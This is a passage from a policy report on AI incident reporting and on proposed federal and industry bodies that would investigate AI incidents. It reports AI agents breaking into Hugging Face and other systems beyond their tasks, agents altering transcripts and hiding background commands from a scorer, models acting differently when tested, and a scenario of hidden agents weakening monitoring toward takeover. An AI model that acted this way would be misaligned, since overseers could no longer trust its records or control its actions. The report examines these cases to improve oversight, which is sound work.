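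In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu hoped for a vote before the Congress ended in early January.

### Should developers have to report near misses?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argues for narrow reporting triggers. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, it warns that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials would miss the important ones. If the definitions were also vague, each company would interpret them differently and nobody could compare their reports.

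The AI Kill Switch Act shows that the second worry is reasonable. Careful lawyers could easily disagree about whether the flattering GPT-4o was pursuing a goal that OpenAI did not intend, since one could say that it had learned to seek approval or that it was just answering badly. A company that guessed wrong could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day.

A narrow trigger also limits a company's legal exposure. A near-miss report documents that the company knew about a danger, and families or state attorneys general might later try to use it in court. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, but both let officials share the reports with other parts of government. Lawyers will have more influence over what a company writes if it has to report more events.

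The Frontier Model Forum prefers that companies share near misses voluntarily. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, including models' ability to act autonomously. The Forum says this has already led to safety improvements, but warns that companies would share less if taking part could trigger a duty to report.

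The concern is fair, but the events of 2026 are not encouraging for the voluntary approach. The agreement had been in place for more than a year when OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the internet in May. Anthropic, another member, started searching its own tests only after OpenAI's public statement in July. If companies exchanged warnings privately, those warnings did not lead Anthropic to search.

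GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and what models do during training, testing and internal use. It points out that the public learned about the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that were attacked and the AI developers' own announcements, not through the reporting laws. To deal with the legal risk, it suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements that would protect companies that report early and candidly. It also wants the rules to specify which data developers must keep.

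California's law already covers internal use in principle, since the reporting form has a question about it and the duty to report applies whether or not a model is on sale. Adding internal use to the law would therefore change little unless California also lowered the threshold for harm.

The number of reports would depend mostly on how a law defined a near miss. If companies had to report every break-in, they would file about 43 reports per million test runs at the rate Anthropic found in its first search, and fewer if they could combine related runs. If they had to report every unsanctioned action, they would file about 82,000 at the rate the UK AI Security Institute found. The tests were too different to compare directly, but an agency could read 43 reports and not 82,000.

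Aviation law requires reports of specific events, such as certain orders from a collision avoidance system, rather than everything that worries a pilot. A similar rule for AI could require a report whenever an agent enters someone else's computer system without permission, even during a test. That would meet the Frontier Model Forum's demand for precision, and would clearly cover the Hugging Face attack and all four of Anthropic's break-ins. It would also have applied on 13 May, when one of OpenAI's agents used a stranger's Hugging Face login, provided that OpenAI noticed. Chatbots that flatter or mislead people would need a separate trigger.

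The forum is right that deadlines should not assume a company already knows the cause of an incident. But a first notice doesn't have to explain the cause, since California lets developers amend their reports and the EU's code provides for follow-up reports.

The American reporting triggers may be difficult to change. Newsom's office defended SB 53 by saying that it "was designed to be updated". Each year, starting by January 2027, a state department must recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to that of a critical safety incident. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same gap in its annual updates. New York's office has more freedom, because it can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation and recommend changes to the law.

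Congress could also stop the states from going further. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep stricter rules, but she had not published new bill text by 26 November (Broadband Breakfast).

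## Proposals for a public body that investigates AI incidents

A company can fully obey a reporting law without anyone independent finding out why an incident happened. OpenAI told the EU authorities about the attack on Hugging Face, but as GovAI points out, EU rules don't require an outside investigation. The laws in California and New York don't require one either. Outsiders could study the attack only because OpenAI invited them, and GovAI thinks the limited scope of such voluntary inquiries left important questions unanswered.

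Mackenzie Arnold, who heads US law and policy at the Institute for Law and AI, and a colleague, Llerena, have proposed a federal investigator for AI incidents. Arnold called companies' voluntary reports "insufficient" and wants reporting to be mandatory and the government to see more of how developers use their models internally. Members of Congress have introduced two bills that would each create an investigative board, and a group of technology companies has drafted a voluntary scheme. The US government had already tried a similar approach for computer security, which lasted three years.

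### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in February 2022. Its part-time members were senior government officials and security specialists from private companies. The board had no power to subpoena documents or testimony, or to punish anyone.

The board published three reports. The first, in 2022, dealt with a flaw in Log4j, a free software component used in a vast number of programs, and warned that unrepaired copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. The second, in 2023, described how Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included some teenagers, broke into well-defended companies, often by tricking employees. Biden had told the board to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies broke into US agencies' networks through a software update, but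 the board never published a review of it.

The board's last report, in April 2024, was the most impressive. In 2023, hackers linked to China had read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. They had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign logins, which let them forge access to accounts. Microsoft published an explanation of how they had probably got the key, then found that it had no evidence for part of that explanation. It told the board about the problem in November 2023 but did not correct the published explanation until March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly. The board concluded that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key, that the intrusion was preventable, and that the company's security culture was inadequate. A month later, Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security.

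A board with no legal power over Microsoft got the company to correct a public explanation, which nobody outside OpenAI was in a position to do for the ChatGPT update that flattered users. But Microsoft cooperated, and the US government is one of its largest customers, so a company with less to lose might have refused.

Witnesses at a Senate hearing in January 2024 disagreed about subpoena power, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued that a subpoena would be useful where companies had profits to protect. John Miller, who represented a technology trade association, opposed the idea. According to the newspaper, conflicts of interest are also likely to be hard to avoid, because security experts move between government and industry and the leading firms have government clients.

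In his written testimony, Herr (2024) compared the Cyber Safety Review Board to the early NTSB. The US first had a body for investigating civil aviation accidents in the 1920s, but did not arrive at the present one until the 1970s, after significant battles over membership, size and independence. In *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), an Atlantic Council report published three weeks after the hearing, DFRLab likewise hoped that the board would "grow and mature".

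In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all Department of Homeland Security (DHS) advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies, and never finished its review. Four Democratic senators later asked DHS to bring the board back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*. DHS could end the board easily because an executive order had created it. DHS had drafted *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) to put the board into law, but Congress didn't pass it.

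### Two bills and an industry exchange

Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. The bill would create an independent board with subpoena power and require the board to publish its findings (ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*). The president would appoint the board's five members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

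On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the bill has rules on the board's access to information, but neither that article nor ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* mentions a subpoena. Both bills will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

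The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, put forward the industry scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), for comment on 4 August. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

| | ROOT CAUSE Act | Markey's bill | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What opens an investigation | A majority vote of the board, under published criteria | A major cybersecurity incident; the board would also examine near misses | A report from a member |
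| Power to compel evidence | No subpoena in published summaries | Subpoena | None, but members agree to preserve evidence |
| Access to models and staff | Depends on the bill's rules on access to information | The board can subpoena witnesses; no reported right to run a model | By agreement |
| Independence | Inside CISA | Separate federal body | Run by its participants, with government agencies as observers |
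| Publication | Recommendations, with protection for sensitive material | Public findings and recommendations | A factual report within 30 days "when appropriate" |
| Protection from liability | The board doesn't assign liability | Anonymised near-miss reports | None |
| Power to order changes | None | None | None |

GovAI recommends what reporting laws should require but doesn't design a particular board. It wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also wants developers to plan repairs and somebody to check that they make them.

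In 2025 the researcher Alejandro Ortega proposed a stronger regime, limited to threats to national security. A developer would have to write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system and notify a government agency of incidents afterwards. The agency would then help rewrite the developer's security and safety procedures. Ortega modelled this on nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research, where American authorities already have a say in what operators change after an incident. But his regime covers systems after deployment, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

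### What SAFE borrows from aviation

SAFE's reporting triggers are unusually clear. Members would report an AI system that enters or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes a line from the draft: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A company would therefore have to report an event even if its model believed it was in a simulation, so SAFE would cover all of Anthropic's break-ins.

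Members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, report to SAFE within four business days, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. The duty to tell affected organisations could have mattered most in 2026. That May, one of OpenAI's agents used a stranger's Hugging Face login. A member whose agent did this would have had to warn Hugging Face if it had noticed. But Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't belong to the alliance when it published the draft.

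The Linux Foundation, which hosts the consultation, cites NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots as a precedent. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the "harness", the software that runs an agent and can monitor everything the agent does, is the equivalent of a flight recorder. NASA collects written accounts from people who noticed something dangerous, but it doesn't investigate accidents. The NTSB does, using flight recorders that it can require an airline to hand over. SAFE would ask members to preserve records as detailed as a flight recorder's, but it couldn't make a member produce them.

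NASA's system also depends on the FAA's promise of limited immunity. SAFE has no regulator behind it to promise this, and Axios found no safe harbour in the draft. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. According to Axios, the alliance is counting on security specialists' habit of sharing threat information to carry over. But that information is mostly about attackers, and a company that reports a break-in by its own agent may be disclosing something it is liable for.

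Another difficulty is that the participants would be examining one another. The Linux Foundation promises independent governance, in which no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, raised the problem of a consortium largely controlled by one company. The alliance's move to the foundation that September should help, but a reviewer might still hesitate to criticise a big customer or supplier.

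SAFE could still be useful well before any law takes effect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said existing channels for reporting software flaws don't suit agents, because when a model uses access it should never have had, there may be no flaw to patch or catalogue (Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). He expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, since an agent that tests a boundary and fails rarely makes the news. SAFE's organisers also want to publish reusable tests and detection rules, which other companies could run on their own agents the same day.

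### Powers the investigators at OpenAI lacked

The investigators whom OpenAI invited worked under several limits. Different powers would have removed them, and no single proposal provides them all.

| Limit at OpenAI | What would have removed it | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI excluded training, its safeguards and the events of May | Investigators who set their own scope | Markey; the ROOT CAUSE Act to some extent |
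| OpenAI selected the transcripts | A subpoena for complete records | Markey |
| Some early messages no longer existed | A duty to preserve data | GovAI; SAFE for its members |
| The investigators spoke only with nine researchers | Power to call witnesses, including managers | Markey |
| They couldn't run the main model | A right to have experiments run on it | No proposal explicitly |
| OpenAI could redact the report | Investigators who decide what to publish, within secrecy law | Markey in part |
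| They had six days and relied on free computing credits | Permanent staff and a budget | Depends on Congress |

Subpoenas have limits, and the threat of one probably matters more than its use. A subpoena can only compel people to hand over evidence that still exists. OpenAI's staff erased the agents' early messages in July when they rebuilt a system, before anyone expected an inquiry. A company can also contest a subpoena in court for months. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, but it gets most of its evidence from the companies it brings in as parties to its investigations.

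A board also can't easily use a subpoena to get results from an experiment that nobody has run. The most informative evidence in Anthropic's cases came from restarting a model partway through its attack and changing one condition, or from retraining a copy on different exercises. A board would need the right to specify such experiments. It shouldn't need to take the model away, since that would create another place it could be stolen from. Investigators could write the instructions, watch the developer's staff run the model on the company's own computers, and receive the complete results. The NTSB did something comparable when Volvo simulated the Tempe crash, although Volvo ran the simulation by itself.

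Such investigations would be expensive. The three investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 in computing credits, mostly to have a model read transcripts, and retraining a frontier model could cost far more. If a board had to ask the developer for free computing, the developer could limit the investigation without refusing any request. A law could make developers pay into a common fund, so that no company paid for or controlled its own inquiry, but neither bill appears to provide for one.

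It isn't even clear that either board could have taken the case. Markey's bill covers incidents involving federal civilian systems and other systems, "particularly" those that support critical infrastructure. Hugging Face hosts models for many developers, but it isn't an obvious example of critical infrastructure, as a power grid or a hospital is. The ROOT CAUSE Act covers major incidents that affect national security, and its board would have to publish its criteria for choosing them. A board needs some discretion over which incidents it investigates. The Cyber Safety Review Board produced about one report a year, and at that pace it would have needed six years to report separately on the six break-ins during tests that developers and the UK institute disclosed in 2026. But if a narrow majority can decline a case, the board may leave the most embarrassing incidents uninvestigated. Congress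 could avoid this by requiring an investigation of a few specified events, as it does for aviation accidents.

Even a board with subpoena power sometimes won't know whose agent to examine. Hugging Face, for example, announced its break-in before anyone had told it that OpenAI's agents were responsible. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions back to the company that runs it.

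The victim may also be in another country. When Markey introduced his bill, OpenAI had just confirmed that its agents had accessed a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency, SC Media reported. An American board could demand OpenAI's transcripts but not the Australian logs. AI has no equivalent of the aviation treaty under which the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries where it was designed, built and registered may send representatives who share in the evidence.

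### When somebody intended the harm

One objection to copying the NTSB is that most cyber incidents involve an attacker, while most air accidents don't. An attacker might study the published report and adapt, and won't come to an interview. When a crash looks like a deliberate crime, the FBI takes over from the NTSB, because gathering evidence for a prosecution requires secrecy that a public inquiry can't offer.

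The Cyber Safety Review Board largely avoided the difficulty of investigating attackers by studying the defenders. Without speaking to the Chinese hackers, it found that Microsoft should have retired the stolen key years earlier. If criminals used a model for an attack, an AI board could likewise investigate why the developer's safeguards had failed and leave the criminals to the police.

The intruders in the Hugging Face attack were AI agents belonging to the company under investigation, and they had left a detailed record of their reasoning, which put investigators in a better position than they would have been with human hackers. The investigators still had to allow for tampering, because agents had changed parts of some transcripts, and they worried that the model helping them read the evidence might deceive them.

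If a board published exactly how a company's monitor missed an attack, future AI agents could learn this through a web search or from their training data. Published information has already affected what agents expect: OpenAI's agents expected a scorer that would check their methods because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym. The board could instead publish its findings and recommendations and give the details of the monitor only to other developers. The researchers who found the gap in DNA screening shared their sensitive data through a similar arrangement.

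### Learning without excusing

Fear of punishment keeps people from talking to investigators, but victims are entitled to more than a list of lessons. American aviation law deals with this by separating the evidence from the investigators' conclusions. A family suing an airline can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's final report to prove its case, but it can use the facts that investigators collected and demand documents from the airline. The Federal Aviation Administration can still impose penalties. The board can therefore explain the causes of an accident plainly without deciding who is liable.

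Press accounts describe the ROOT CAUSE Act's liability protection differently. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the board's reviews would not assign liability, but ExecutiveGov writes that nobody would face liability based on the findings. The first version would only stop the board from ruling on liability itself, while the second would also stop courts from relying on its findings, which would protect companies much more.

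GovAI's suggested safe harbour, which would protect companies that report early and candidly, could likewise be narrow or broad. A narrow version would keep the report itself out of court but leave the logs and emails available to anyone with a legal right to them. The families suing OpenAI over deaths would lose little, and might learn of events the company would otherwise not have written down. A broad version would protect the company from penalties for the event it reported, which could reward it for confessing to something it had knowingly allowed.

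The FAA's promise to pilots has sensible limits. It doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and a pilot can't rely on it repeatedly. It protects an individual who made a mistake at work. A large company is in a different position because it can pay a fine, employs lawyers, and may have created the conditions for the mistake. In an AI company, the engineer who noticed something odd and let a test continue probably needs protection more than the company does. None of the published summaries of the two bills mentions protection for individual employees.

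### "Rogue" agents and the people who ran them

Axios put "rogue AI agents" in its headline about SAFE, and Cybersecurity Dive wrote that OpenAI's models "went rogue". The phrase is partly accurate, since the agents did things nobody had asked for, but it leaves out the decisions people made. People at OpenAI switched off some safeguards, used a test in which many of the tasks may have been impossible, let an earlier run continue after staff found agents probing the network, and resumed testing two days after repairing a system the agents had broken into.

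Air accident investigators know the problem of inquiries that stop at "pilot error". After the Uber crash in Tempe, the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but its recommendations were about how Uber and the authorities managed testing. An AI inquiry that stopped at the agent's behaviour would lead mainly to changes in the agent's training, and would not address the managers who decide how quickly to test and how to respond to a warning.

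The opposite mistake is also possible. Anthropic at first blamed its break-ins mainly on operations, then later withdrew that explanation. A company may prefer whichever explanation implies a cheaper fix or is better for its reputation, and this will vary from case to case. That is a good reason to have someone outside the company choose the investigation's questions. Critics told CyberScoop, whose report SC Media relayed, that companies have too much control over inquiries into their own breaches.

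As written, Markey's bill deals with this best, because it directs the board to look at organisational and systemic factors as well as technical ones, and at failures of government oversight. SAFE's reviews would include monitoring and "human operations", but other companies conducting a confidential review seem unlikely to ask whether a launch date was too ambitious. To find that out, investigators need internal messages and interviews with the people who set the date, because running the model again wouldn't show it.

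### Who could order a change

Neither bill would let its board order a company to do anything. The NTSB can't either, but it works alongside the FAA, which can ground an aircraft. Federal law also requires the transportation secretary to reply to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days. No US agency has authority over AI developers comparable to the FAA's. An AI board would have to send most of its recommendations to the company it had criticised and wait for a response.

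The follow-up GovAI calls for would help. A law could require the developer to answer each recommendation by a fixed date, publish the answer, and let the board check the repair. The NTSB grades replies to its recommendations, but the Potomac collision showed that a poor grade doesn't always produce a change. Still, a developer that had publicly promised a repair would find it harder not to follow through.

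Ortega's agency would go further by helping to rewrite the developer's procedures. That would be quicker, and NHTSA, which got Tesla to recall two million cars, shows that one agency can both investigate and compel action. But if a procedure failed, the agency would have to investigate something it had approved. It would also have to keep its technical judgement current as developers replaced their models every few months.

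It would be better to keep investigation and emergency powers in separate agencies. The AI Kill Switch Act would let DHS order a company to slow or shut down a model the government considers too dangerous, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). An independent board could recommend that DHS use this power, just as the NTSB urged the FAA to close the helicopter route. But if Congress passed both that bill and the ROOT CAUSE Act, the board would sit inside DHS and might have to examine its own department's decisions, such as a delay in shutting down a dangerous model.

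A separate body created by law would be harder to close than the Cyber Safety Review Board was, but its members could still face pressure. For example, President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman in May 2025, before his term ended.

### Chatbots and biological design tools

Both bills were responses to cyberattacks, and they focus on cyber incidents. The ChatGPT update that made it flatter users was not a security breach, so neither board could have investigated it without stretching the meaning of a cyber incident. SAFE would also exclude it. GovAI's recommendations could cover it if lawmakers defined serious incidents broadly enough.

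Wei and Heim define an incident by its effects, as any event that caused real harm or could have done. A board using this definition would not need a new mandate each time developers invented a new kind of system. Wei and Heim don't claim that a law could use the definition as it stands, and Congress would have to add a threshold, such as a death or evidence of serious harm to many users. To investigate a chatbot, the board would then need a large random sample of conversations, strict rules for handling them, and epidemiologists. In the case of OpenAI's flattering model, investigators would also want the company to retrain the model without user ratings and see whether the flattery stopped. A board of cybersecurity specialists would be poorly placed to judge the results.

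If an incident involved a biological design tool, a power to demand records only from AI companies would be almost useless, because DNA suppliers, laboratories and hospitals would hold most of the evidence. Investigators would also arrive after doctors, public health officials and quite possibly the FBI, none of whom would want to hand the case to a new board. Ortega's regime at least treats hazardous biological research as a comparable field, but it would place duties on providers of frontier AI.

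For incidents involving biology, it may be most practical for the existing authorities to lead and for an AI board to lend them specialists. The specialists could test whether a saved version of a tool could produce the sequence in question, and advise on what a seized computer might contain. The NTSB already works in roughly this way on car crashes. It studies the automation and leaves any criminal case to the local police.

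## The argument that incident-based oversight comes too late

An incident investigation can start only after something has gone wrong. Critics who think this makes the method unsuitable for AI raise three problems. AI systems may improve faster than investigators and legislators can respond. The first really serious incident may be irreversible, so its lessons would come too late to use. More capable systems may also hide what they do, so that people see fewer incidents even as the danger grows. These problems need different remedies, because investigating faster would not help with incidents that nobody notices.

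### How much changes during an investigation

The response time, T, runs from an event to a change in practice or law meant to prevent a repeat. If AI capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>T/d</sup> in that time. A common measure of capability is METR's estimate of the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have both put the recent doubling time for task length at about four months.

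The outside investigators published their report on the Hugging Face attack 44 days after the attack ended. If d is four months, the best models could by then handle tasks about 1.3 times as long as when it ended. The NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash, and over that time task length would grow by a factor of 32. METR's estimates of d have ranged from about 89 days for the period since 2024 to about seven months for the period since 2019, so the table includes both values.

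| Response | Time taken | Growth if d is 89 days | Growth if d is 4 months | Growth if d is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restores the old GPT-4o | 5 days | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Outside report on the Hugging Face attack | 44 days | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| NTSB report on the Tempe crash | 20 months | About 115 | 32 | 7 |
| Tesla's Autopilot recall | 28 months | About 760 | 128 | 16 |

Driving software did not improve at these rates. The last two rows show how far AI agents would advance during an equally long inquiry into one of them. They also show how sensitive the result is to d. Halving d squares the growth factor, so 32 becomes 1,024.

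These factors describe the length of tasks, and a model that can work alone for 32 times as long isn't 32 times as dangerous. One new ability could matter more than any increase in length. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) cites GPT-3, which OpenAI built much like its earlier models but larger, and which turned out to be able to learn a new task from a few examples. The recent measurements are also uncertain, because the best models have reached 16 hours, and METR considers anything above that unreliable with its current set of tasks.

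A long T also matters less for findings that still apply to the next model, such as the danger of giving agents impossible tasks. Shortening T doesn't help if the change doesn't work. OpenAI blocked the test behind the Hugging Face attack a week after the attack ended, but another of its agents escaped in September.

AI can also speed up the response to an incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an LLM sorting through security data helped detect the break-in, and that AI agents then reconstructed the attack from its logs. CyberScoop pointed out that this was still too slow to prevent the loss. Defenders who need a person's approval for each step are also at a disadvantage against agents that don't.

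Legislators can't speed up their work in the same way. In December 2026 Congress still hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones, or whether the Senate needed a new committee for AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If AI speeds up investigations but not legislation, most of T will soon be the time politicians take to act on findings they already have.

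### When nobody can undo the first serious event

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that a good record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier to neglect warnings. But Challenger is also a good argument for studying near misses. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier shuttle flights, but NASA launched despite this evidence, and a failed seal led to the explosion.

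How many warnings to expect depends on how common severe events are compared with mild ones. In many kinds of disaster, small events outnumber large ones in a regular pattern called a power law. If AI incidents followed a power law, the chance that an event of at least severity s would also reach a higher severity S would be (s/S)<sup>a</sup>. The exponent a describes how quickly events become rarer as they become more severe. If that chance is p, it takes 1/p events on average to get the first one that reaches S. The expected number of milder events before it is therefore:

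(S/s)<sup>a</sup> − 1

Suppose s is $1 million of damage and S is $1 billion, the amount in California's definition of a catastrophic risk, so that S/s is 1,000. We should then expect 999 milder events before the first catastrophe if a is 1, but only about 31 if a is 0.5. People won't notice all of the milder events, so the table allows for different rates of detection.

| Assumption | Warnings detected if a = 1 | Chance of none | Warnings detected if a = 0.5 | Chance of none |
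|---|---|---|---|---|
| People detect every event | 999 | 0.1% | About 31 | 3% |
| People detect one in ten | About 100 | 1% | About 3 | 25% |
| People detect one in 100, because systems conceal more | About 10 | 9% | About 0.3 | 77% |
| People detect one in ten, but the mildest events do ten times the damage | About 10 | 9% | About 0.9 | 53% |

With a at 0.5 and one event in ten detected, we would expect three warnings on average but have a one in four chance of getting none. That chance is much higher if incidents are better concealed. The same is true if incidents become more severe, which could happen if companies gave agents access to more important systems. If even the mildest incidents caused $10 million of damage, one only 100 times worse would reach $1 billion.

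This is an illustration, not an estimate. Nobody knows the value of *a* for AI incidents, or whether they follow a power law at all, and the existing collections are too selective to show it. The formula also assumes that events are independent and that people learn nothing from them, although oversight is meant to make later events rarer. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this sort of reasoning as a basis for policy. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound foundation, because there are no comparable past events and no precise model to derive them from. That is a good reason not to put any number from the table into a law. The table can still show which assumptions affect the result, and the assumption about detection affects it a great deal.

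The warnings also have to come early enough. If 31 milder events came at one a week, investigators would have about seven months before the catastrophe. At one a day they would have a month, less time than the outside investigators needed to report on Hugging Face.

Small incidents can only warn of a large one if the causes are similar. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe two other cases from 2026 alongside the Hugging Face attack. One agent ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Another got somebody into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. In each case the agent did what it took to complete its task, so investigating the gym bookings might have revealed something relevant to the attack. But a catastrophe with a different cause, such as an engineered pathogen, might not be preceded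 by smaller incidents with the same cause.

### Fewer visible warnings

Over 100 AI experts wrote the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026). The report found that models can recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Early incidents would therefore understate the risk from a model that behaves well only when it detects that it may be checked.

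Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, took this worry much further in an essay that called the attack possibly the last warning. She had expected a few agents that had escaped separately, but she found agents that organised large projects together, and some that risked their own tasks to run experiments for the others. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the record show one command while a different one ran in the background. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but a person reading the same records could have been misled too.

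Cotra compared the attack with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, typically a single agent editing a test to make it pass. The attack felt to her like more than half the distance from that cheating to an AI takeover. After another jump of that size, she argued, agents might try hard to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. She thought they would probably be capable of this within six months, by the end of February 2027. The hidden agents could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models, while the company handed over more and more of its work to them. By the time the agents controlled the company, governments and armed forces might depend on its systems. Such agents would try to avoid notice, and companies might play down what they did notice, so people might not get another warning as clear as July's.

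Cotra had studied the evidence more closely than almost anyone, but her "more than halfway" is an impression, because nobody has a way to measure the distance. The later steps also depend on one another, and any of them could fail. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, so the attack doesn't show how well they could have hidden. Even her six-month forecast will be hard to check, since a group that hid successfully wouldn't appear in the news.

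OpenAI's September escape showed that July was not literally the last warning. Some security specialists also read the attack differently, including Recorded Future, a company that sells security services. Its paper *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* (2026) calls the attack concerning, but not for the reasons OpenAI gave, and warns against exaggerated claims. This reading is compatible with Cotra's, because poor management could have let the agents out even if they had also become better at working together.

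Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about detection. They regard deception by AI as an important engineering problem, and point out that advances in AI help the people looking for deception too. Defenders can also examine a model's internal workings. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system that behaves badly in a minor role to be shut down and redesigned long before anyone trusts it with a bigger one. This part of their argument fits the July attack poorly, because OpenAI let its test continue in June after staff had noticed agents misbehaving.

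If concealment improves, the number of reported incidents becomes harder to interpret. A fall from 100 reports a year to 50 could mean half as many incidents happened, or that the same number happened and people noticed half as many. Testing detection directly is one way to tell which. If testers staged 50 break-ins and a company's monitors caught five, a reasonable first guess would be that one in ten incidents is reported. METR's attempts to get past the monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic were tests of this kind, although real agents may hide in ways human testers don't think of.

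### How much evidence to ask for

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma": governments may get stuck with measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. Researchers have been arguing about when governments should act since at least 2024, when California was debating SB 1047.

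*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a statement published by 17 academics in September 2024 (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), argued that evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". The academics feared that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. But Transformer, a publication about AI policy, read such calls for evidence as suggesting that governments should ignore catastrophic risks until someone proved they existed.

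Casper and colleagues replied that waiting doesn't produce good evidence, because AI companies hold much of it and decide what to release. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company never published an account of what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers they discover. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by asking for more proof. Casper and colleagues also criticised the statement for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to AI companies. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't make the statement's argument wrong.

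Casper and colleagues argue mainly that two kinds of rule need different amounts of evidence. "Substantive" rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. "Process" rules govern how developers go about their work, as a requirement to print nutrition labels does for food companies. The paper accepts that a poor understanding of the risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But Casper and colleagues think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the European Union had already made incident reporting compulsory.

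The two sides are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted more transparency, reports of harm after release, and an early warning system, but they said less about what the law should require. Neither side opposes incident reporting, and an investigation after a serious event would probably satisfy both. They may still disagree about restricting a system before it has hurt anyone, which somebody worried about an irreversible first event would want to do.

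More evidence might not have settled that disagreement. The Hugging Face attack produced an enormous amount of evidence, yet five months later Congress had several bills and no clear consensus on which ideas to keep.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit harm that nobody predicted. Many of the measures they recommend would help however AI develops, including compulsory reports of harm, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems, and stronger defences for hospitals and power grids. They also favour making AI models widely available so that defenders can use them, but admit that this could backfire if AI became very hard to control. They therefore want policymakers to be ready to change course. Resilience works well against many kinds of misuse, since it helps even if the attacker's tool is unfamiliar, but it is less effective against an event from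 which no hospital or power grid could recover.

### Four ways to act sooner

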